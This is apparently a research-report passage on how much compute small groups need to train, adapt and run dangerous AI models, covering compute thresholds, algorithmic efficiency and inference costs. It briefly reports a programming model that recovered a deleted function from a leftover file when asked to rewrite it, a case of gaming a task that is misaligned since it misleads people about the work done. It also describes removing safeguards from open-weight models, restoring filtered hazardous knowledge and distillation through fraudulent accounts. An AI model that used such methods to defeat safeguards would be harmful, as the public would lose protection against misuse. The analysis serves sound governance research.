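The three Chinese models in the table fall below both thresholds, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure excludes post-training and is only 3% below the European threshold, so its full total probably exceeds that threshold. GPT-5 falls below the Californian threshold if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, although OpenAI treated the model as a biological risk.

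Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that such thresholds would fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". The ECI data supports her. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Alibaba released the version of Qwen3 in the table. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute as Qwen3 but scored less than two points higher. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that some people blame xAI's less advanced training methods for Grok 4 not standing out.

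Compute spent after training is another problem for thresholds. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a model below a legal threshold could therefore become as capable as one above it. There are limits, since a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute. But a rule that counted this compute would depend on how people used the model, which regulators can't know when a developer trains it.

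Shortly before Hooker's paper, Heim and Koessler made the case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see compute as a first filter. Because it is easy to measure and tends to rise with capability, regulators can use it to choose which models to test directly. They accept that thresholds are not enough on their own and need regular updates, and they suggest studying "effective compute", which would adjust for better training methods. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, likewise describe thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to choose models for closer attention.

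The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Hooker's evidence is mostly against using FLOP to measure danger, and Heim and Koessler's argument doesn't depend on using it that way. A compute threshold works well enough for finding the largest companies. Only a few developers can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, and they are the most likely to reach a new dangerous capability first. The threshold works much worse for finding a small group that wants to reproduce a capability the leading companies had a year ago, since such a group can stay well below both legal thresholds.

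Lowering the threshold would catch more of these groups, but it would also cover many harmless projects. Even the current thresholds will soon cover many models. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, up from one in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover still more, including Trinity Large's successor if Arcee's next training run is three times as large.

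## How much less does it take to adapt an existing model?

A group that downloads an open-weight model skips the original training, which for a model in the dangerous range would cost $4 million to $14 million in chip rental. Adapting the model can then cost anywhere from a few dollars to more than the original training, depending on what the group wants to change.

Suppose the engineers in the earlier example download a dense model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tune it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 full-length books. The usual rule gives

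6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

That is about 240,000 times less than the 10^24 FLOP run they had planned. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one H100 would get through that smaller amount in just under three hours, at a rental cost of $6.

But one H100 couldn't do this in the ordinary way, because the model wouldn't fit in its memory. Training has to store every parameter, the latest correction to it, and running averages that help set the size of the next correction. Together these usually take about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 terabytes, the memory of 14 H100s, not counting the text it is processing.

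Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need even more memory for the same arithmetic. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on those 10 million tokens would take half as many FLOP as fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model, because only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. But all 671 billion have to be in memory, which takes about 134 H100s. Developers can reduce the memory needed a lot by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of extra ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that brings the requirement down to two or three H100s.

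So memory mostly determines how many chips the group needs, and FLOP determine how long it needs them. Neither is much of an obstacle in this example. The right 10 million tokens could easily cost more than the chips, and the group needs someone who can choose them and tell whether the training worked.

### Three different aims

A group might adapt a model to remove its refusals, teach it new knowledge, or improve its existing skills. Researchers have repeatedly found that removing an open-weight model's refusals takes little compute. But a model that never refuses is only as dangerous as its abilities allow, and improving those takes more.

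### Teaching a model what it doesn't know

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can make dangerous knowledge hard to add later by leaving it out of the original training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents on hazardous biology, using a list of about 6,000 technical terms. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of all documents. Other filters used a small AI classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged, and each added less than 1% to the compute.

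The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the strictly filtered one 35%, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered model scored about the same as guessing. The models did about equally well on other subjects.

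Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The arithmetic for this is

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about nine H100-hours. In practice it took 17 hours on two H200s, so the real figure was 34 chip-hours, or about $70. The filtered models held out more than ten times longer than models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after the original training.

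That much training still takes little compute, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They found that it wasn't enough to restore the knowledge, but not how much would have been. If an attacker needed 100 times as much, it would take 3,400 chip-hours, or five chips for a month, and cost about $7,000. For a model ten times larger, it would cost about $70,000. Filtering would have to raise the cost far more than that before the attacker needed a large provider.

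Data is a bigger obstacle. The 300 million tokens came from about 24,000 papers, each used twice, so 100 times as much fresh text would require about 2.4 million papers on the same narrow subject. Another team had spent over $200,000 creating the collection of papers and the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's data to cost perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their harmless substitute.

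More training on narrow data can also make a model worse at unfamiliar problems. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning two small models on biological problems. Their scores on familiar kinds of problem kept rising, but their scores on unfamiliar kinds peaked early and then fell. The unfamiliar kinds would matter more to a group trying to do something new in a laboratory.

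Filtering has weaknesses too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Their models were also small and weak by current standards, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a weapons project needs. Above all, a developer has to filter before training, so filtering can't fix unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

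### Making a model better at what it can do

The main way to strengthen a model's reasoning is reinforcement learning, which rewards its better attempts at problems. DeepSeek used it to turn DeepSeek-V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a trial version and 80 hours to train R1 itself, and used another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare examples. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is a nineteenth of the chip-hours used to train V3, and the engineers' 1,000 chips could do the work in about six days.

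Training for a narrow task can cost much less. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports training a model to do online research for about $1,700, most of it for 750 hours on A100s. An earlier project with a similar aim cost over $30,000.

These figures cover only the final, successful runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts all the compute used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the chip-hours overall, and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. If DeepSeek's experience was similar, R1 cost over $3 million in compute, not $294,000. A group copying a published recipe could skip many of those experiments, but to apply it to a new subject, the group would need to design new problems and a reliable way to score the answers.

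Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that it achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining, so renting the chips costs more than the FLOP count suggests. For the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, the chips that updated the parameters spent about three quarters of their time waiting for other chips to produce attempts. INTELLECT-2 showed that scattered machines can produce the attempts, so a group could split much of the work among several small providers.

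### A growing share of training

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 5,000 chip-hours for post-training out of a total of 2.788 million, or less than 0.2%. R1's training, a few weeks later, raised the share to about 5%. According to figures from Morrison and colleagues, the last stages of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, mostly reinforcement learning, took about 8% of the chip-hours in the final runs.

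The best share of compute for reinforcement learning may be higher still. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates it at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. The share rose steadily with size, but these models are tiny, so the exact percentages may not hold for large ones.

The most striking example is Composer 2.5, a programming model that the software company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, which Epoch AI puts at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, then Cursor's part was

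5.8 × 10^24 × 85 / 15 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly six times the compute used in the original training and 33 times that of the run the engineers had planned. At the working speed assumed for an H100, it would take over 20 million chip-hours.

Cursor gained a lot by adapting an existing model. In the company's own comparison, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 69.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Composer 2, built from the same starting model, had scored 61.7%. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two training phases, first more pretraining to add knowledge and then large-scale reinforcement learning.

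A hidden group would find this hard to copy even if it had the chips. Cursor could train on what real users did with its product, and for Composer 2.5 it used 25 times as many artificial programming tasks as before. Those tasks needed constant checking. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a case in which the model, asked to rewrite a deleted function, recovered part of it from a leftover file instead.

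### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, access to specialised data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

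At $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours, enough to run 1,000 H100s for about three weeks. The imagined attacker therefore had nearly as much compute as the engineers had wanted for their own model.

For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist problems and taught it to use a web browser better. It improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two were about equal on average. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, the point at which a model would significantly help beginners create known biological threats.

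Training a model on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it never did better than o3. On simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that the specialised training did not fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

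OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and OpenAI released the original model. The study supports only the conclusion that in mid-2025, skilled people with a lot of compute could not turn this model into something clearly more dangerous than o3. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that more pretraining might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning couldn't. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those.

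They also found that mild filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they could find on their subject, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

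The cyber result is the most outdated, because newer models have partly overcome the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back. By mid-2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about level with the first model that OpenAI classed as High for cyber capability, at least on short tasks, without any help from an attacker. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers run worst-case fine-tuning tests before every open-weight release, and warns that current safeguards usually fail against people who can modify the model.

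### Copying another model's answers

Distillation can replace much of the compute-intensive reinforcement learning. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 example answers, mostly from an early version of R1, and used them to teach smaller open-weight models to reason. The answers averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1,250 H100-hours. That is less than a hundredth of the chip-hours R1 took, although the smaller models didn't become as good as R1.

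Anyone can distil an open-weight model, but distilling a better, closed one requires access, which the company that runs it can refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market of intermediaries who hide where the requests come from.

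Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90–99%. A cut of that size would still let through between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the 16 million exchanges. The upper figure is twice the size of DeepSeek's collection, so the defences may do more to slow a large company than to stop a small group with a narrow aim.

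### What compute providers could block

The table shows how many H100-class chips a customer would have to rent for a month to do each kind of work. The third row counts A100s as H100s, which somewhat overstates the number of chips needed for that job.

| Adaptation | Chip-hours | Chips for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 3, in theory | under 1 |
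| Trying to restore filtered knowledge to a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 34 | under 1 |
| Training a model for online research | 750 | 1 |
| Distilling 800,000 answers into a 70-billion-parameter model | 1,250 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | about 200 |
| OpenAI's imagined attacker | 500,000 or more | about 700 or more |
| Composer 2.5 | over 20 million, estimated | about 30,000 |

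Compute providers can't plausibly stop a group from removing a model's refusals or fine-tuning it on a modest amount of text. The compute orders are too small to stand out, and the group could buy the few chips it needs. To stop groups from adding dangerous knowledge to a model, controlling the most dangerous data and filtering it out of new open-weight models looks more promising. To limit distillation from closed models, it is more useful to put pressure on the companies that run them.

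Large-scale reinforcement learning is the only kind of adaptation that providers might block. A job on the scale of Composer 2.5 needs a big data centre, which few companies could supply. Training like R1's would be harder to block, because 200 chips for a month is an ordinary order that many smaller sellers could fill.

Some providers could see what a customer is training a model to do, as well as how much compute it orders. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by Fireworks, which hosts both the model and the reinforcement learning. A company in that position could refuse the work. But a group with something to hide would probably rent only the chips and do the training itself, if it had the skill.

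## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The compute needed to train a model to a given capability is probably falling by a factor of three to ten each year. This range is a judgement based on estimates that run from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

To measure how fast required compute is falling, an analyst picks a fixed capability, such as a score on a set of tests, and looks for the least training compute any model had used to reach it by each date. If that figure was 10^25 FLOP one year and 2.5 × 10^24 the next, required compute fell fourfold. Many developers don't disclose their compute, so the analyst can easily miss the model that used the least.

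### Fewer FLOP and cheaper FLOP

Training also gets cheaper when chips do more work per dollar, and the two gains multiply:

yearly fall in cost = yearly fall in FLOP × yearly rise in FLOP per dollar

Suppose that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing. The cost of reaching a given capability then falls 4.2-fold a year. After three years, reaching it takes 1/27 of the compute and 1/74 of the money. A training run that initially took 10^25 FLOP and cost $14 million would then take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $190,000.

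The 1.4-fold figure is reasonable over the long run. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and Epoch AI's figure for AI chips is 1.3-fold. But groups that rent chips pay the market price, which rose about 30% per GPU-hour in 2026. If efficiency tripled while rents rose that much, the cost of a run on the same chips fell only by a factor of 2.3.

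The number of H100-equivalents a group needs depends only on how much the required FLOP falls. If efficiency tripled every year, a job that took 1,000 chips for a month would need 37 chips for the same time three years later.

### The eight-month halving

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. A model's prediction error is called its loss. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to a model's size and training data:

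loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large the model. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each token counts for more every year, by a fixed percentage for each, and they estimated the two percentages by fitting the formula to the 231 models. Training FLOP are about 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth in efficiency.

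In the study's preferred version, required compute halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall per year (1.8 to 6.3). People often round the yearly figure to threefold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on this study for its range of two- to sixfold. A later recalculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5- to 64-fold.

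Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues never saw a gain that large in their data. They warned that some methods might help only at large scale, and that their results weren't good evidence that anyone could train a tiny model to match a huge one.

The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) compared this kind of fit with controlled experiments that varied only the amount of data. Extra data seemed to help much more in the experiments than in the fit, so the fit may attribute too much progress to better algorithms. Whitfill's first rough estimate is that the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Because progress compounds, a threefold yearly gain would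 fall to about 13% if the rate were nine times slower.

### Newer estimates

Estimates based on more recent models are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, which Epoch AI also uses for the ECI. They assumed that

ability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because all the models in a family share a training method and differ mainly in size. This gave k = 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so required compute fell by a factor of

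exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The three families taken separately gave rates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. The estimate of k rests on only 12 models, which explains much of this spread.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is an attempt to separate progress that all developers share from the skill of particular companies. It uses the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

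The least compute used to reach a fixed score fell much faster. Among major developers, it fell 50-fold in about two years, or sevenfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. But the score was only 15% after correcting for guessing, so these figures may not apply to models anywhere near the dangerous range. Mertens and colleagues also found that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Microsoft's lead may come partly from its small Phi models, which were trained on a lot of text written by other models.

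*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. It tracks the least compute used to reach each of a dozen capability levels over time. The median reduction was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, but the rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. In the most extreme case, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the level, using an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, although training had not become that much more efficient in a week. Removing Grok 3 and another model that used a lot of compute lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

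The estimated rate of decline varies widely with the models compared, as those discussed earlier show. Five months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of it with an eleventh of the compute, which implies a decline of over 300-fold a year. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the July 2025 version of Qwen3, also five months later, with about 12% less compute, which implies only 1.4-fold a year.

Scher also compared two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and took about a tenth of the training compute. But it reasons at length before answering, so it takes more compute to run than the older one, which offsets some of the saving in training.

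In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed most of this evidence. Its best guess, counting all stages of training, was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Anson Ho, who wrote it, also led the 2024 and 2025 studies, so the three estimates are not fully independent.

### Do small developers gain less?

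*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the threefold yearly gain helps only those who train large models.

They began with a small transformer, the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of model that reads text one word at a time), cut it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other methods they didn't test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study.

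They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. The gap grows because the transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. If the old design's error falls in proportion to C^−a, where C is compute, and the new design's falls in proportion to C^−b, then

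compute saved by the new design ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

When a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. When b is larger, the saving keeps growing.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that size, the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements by 2.6. Together they cut it about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two improvements matter more in larger runs. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total could be as little as 20-fold over a decade, or 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than chips improved.

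The measured rate also depends on which model design is the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with a newer design called mixture-of-experts appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs. But the same series is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so against that baseline it shows no yearly improvement.

The weakest part of this argument is the extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so, as Epoch AI pointed out, the conclusions about 2023 rely on extending a line across about five orders of magnitude. Small changes in the line's slope greatly change the estimate. The conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The experiments also left out post-training and did not test better data directly. A commenter on *We run out of data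 in 2028-2031* objected that much the same improvements cut the compute needed about threefold in a model with 3 million parameters but tenfold in one with 124 million. If so, the components that seemed to help equally at every scale may help more in larger models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but explains it differently. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they may have looked for methods that would be more useful at larger scale. If their compute had stopped growing, they might have found more methods that work at small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future.

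Newer experiments support the idea that progress has been slower at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Required compute fell only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data cut required compute 12-fold and better training methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, again much less than the product of the two. Patel and Han suspect that their runs were too small to benefit from some of the new methods, and that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

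"Small" is misleading for the engineers in the earlier example, because one H100 would finish a run of 10^16 FLOP in about 25 seconds. Their planned run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 77 times as much compute as the 2023 models in the extrapolation, so they would get nearly all the benefit of methods that work best at scale. They could also use the open datasets that Patel and Han tested, which are available to anyone.

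The dispute matters more for forecasts. Developers can't switch from LSTMs to transformers a second time, so the historical rate will continue only if they keep finding improvements of similar size. They still find some. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that matches a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about 20 times less compute. But the design's advantage grows with scale, so designs like this save less compute as the training run needed for a given capability gets smaller.

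### Which rate fits a group training its own model?

The table shows how long required compute would take to fall tenfold at each estimated rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 2 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold | 1.9 years |
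| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | General ability, without distilled models | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All stages of training | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, distillation included | 20-fold | 9 months |

The low figure comes from runs at least 100,000 times smaller than the engineers' run, so it probably understates the rate for a run that large. Scher's figure measures the right thing, since a small group mostly wants to match what leading companies have already done. But later models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests, which makes them seem to have caught up faster than they did. Threefold is a cautious estimate for a group that trains entirely on its own, and tenfold is plausible for one that can learn from stronger models' answers.

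Prices point to a similar rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, it attributed about threefold a year to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. These figures are based on prices for using models, and the cost of training can fall at a different rate.

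### How long until anyone can download it?

For a group that can download a good enough model, the delay before open-weight models catch up matters more than the fall in FLOP needed for a given capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared ECI scores from January to May 2026. On average, the best open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a delay of three months and a gap of 7 points. The change between the two estimates is too small to establish a trend.

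The delay is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of six to seven months for cyberattacks and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI's range for cyberattacks was four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and seven on the long simulated attack.

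All these delays are measured from the release of a closed model. Companies often have stronger models that they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than these delays indicate.

The second delay is how long it takes for a model that fits on one consumer graphics card to match a given frontier model. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated this at 6 to 12 months for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost less than $2,500. The estimate used four measures, including tests of science and general knowledge and a ranking based on users' preferences. It applies to running a finished model, not to training one.

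It is unclear whether the gap between cheap and expensive models will close. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that the answer depends on the metric. An earlier analysis by the same researchers predicted that the two would converge in the long run on text prediction and on ordinary tests, partly because a test has a maximum score, so a weaker model can catch up after the best one reaches it.

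### Why the delays may look too short

When a developer trains a model on problems that closely resemble a benchmark's questions, the model's score rises more than its ability to do other work. Epoch AI warns that this is more common among small open models, so the real delay for consumer cards may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) reports that closed models tend to be more reliable than open models with similar scores.

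In the first months of 2026, a gap of 8 ECI points corresponded to four months, or 2 points a month. At that rough rate, if training for the tests had inflated the open models' scores by 4 points, their true delay would have been about six months rather than four.

Distillation makes the fall in compute look larger in a different way, because the count leaves out the compute used to train the original model. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train, an apparent 33-fold reduction. But training DistilBERT required a trained BERT, and the two runs together used 103% of BERT's training compute.

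Scher sees no good reason to exclude distilled models, since a group can usually learn from whatever models already exist. Distillation does save compute for such a group, but it doesn't help anyone reach a capability that no available model has yet.

Distillation can also shorten the delay for open-weight models, because their developers can train on a closed model's outputs as soon as they have access to it. This doesn't make the downloaded model any less useful. The delay could grow if closed companies blocked distillation or if open-weight developers stopped giving their models away. *My bets on open models* predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will be the first to run into funding trouble, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models will appear three to nine months later.

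## Does running a model still require a large provider?

A group that has a capable model still needs chips to run it. A few rented servers are enough to answer one person's questions or run a single AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a long task by itself. Thousands of agents working for months would need well over 1,000 chips, but the chips don't have to be in one place or come from one company.

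### What it takes to produce a token

Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, a third as much as training on a token. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. A chip that does 10^14 useful FLOP a second can therefore produce about 1,350 tokens a second. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, one chip serves 27 agents, and 1,000 agents need about 37 chips.

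That speed is only a tenth of an H100's peak, but chips reach a much smaller share of their peak when generating text than when training a model. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the example of a provider running Llama 3 70B on eight H100s at 15% of their peak.

The main reason is the time it takes to read the active parameters from memory. For R1, at one byte per parameter, this would take an H100 about 11 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's peak speed. Providers avoid most of this waiting by serving many requests at once, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) calculates that, for a model's final layer, the cost per token falls as the number of simultaneous requests rises, until arithmetic becomes the limit. For an H100 with 16-bit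 parameters, that happens at about 300 requests. A model like R1 needs more, because different tokens use different parameters.

Someone running a single agent can't share the cost in this way. All 671 billion of R1's parameters have to be in memory, which takes nine H100s at one byte per parameter, although the agent needs only 1/27 of one chip's arithmetic capacity. At $2 per chip-hour, the nine chips cost $18 an hour, or $100 per million tokens. If 1,000 agents shared 37 chips, a million tokens would cost about 41 cents. Large providers are therefore far cheaper per token, but a small group can still afford the higher price for a few hours.

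Long tasks need more memory because an agent has to keep its instructions, files and earlier work in its context, and the model stores data for every token of that context. R1 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, so an agent with a context of 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes. For 1,000 such agents, this data alone would fill the memory of 88 H100s.

Agents also read much more than they write. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent program OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, they used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request. Each agent averaged roughly 2,300 tokens a second, so presumably nearly all of this was text the agents read, often the same text many times.

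A model of R1's size would need about 43 H100s to process all those tokens from scratch at the speed chips reach in training, which scales to about 430 for 1,000 agents. Storing text between requests would lower the figure, and the extra arithmetic for long contexts would raise it. A few hundred chips is therefore a more realistic estimate for 1,000 busy agents than 37.

### From one question to thousands of agents

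The table applies these figures to three kinds of misuse, assuming a model of R1's size and 300 chips for every 1,000 agents.

| Use | Example | H100s | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few answers to one person | 100,000 tokens, in about half an hour | 9 | $10 |
| One long autonomous task | One agent for a week | 9 | $3,000 |
| A large workforce | 5,000 agents for six months | 1,500 | $13 million |

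Someone who wants help with a laboratory protocol needs only the first of these, and no plausible pressure on large providers would stop them from getting it. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so the person would need to rent two servers, which many small companies could supply. A group planning a single long cyberattack could do the same or buy nine H100s for about $225,000.

The workforce of 5,000 agents needs more chips than the engineers in the earlier example wanted for training. But the agents don't have to exchange corrections several times a second, as chips in a training run do. Each copy of the model can run separately, so the group could use about 94 lots of 16 chips from different sellers. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects this to make customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls less effective.

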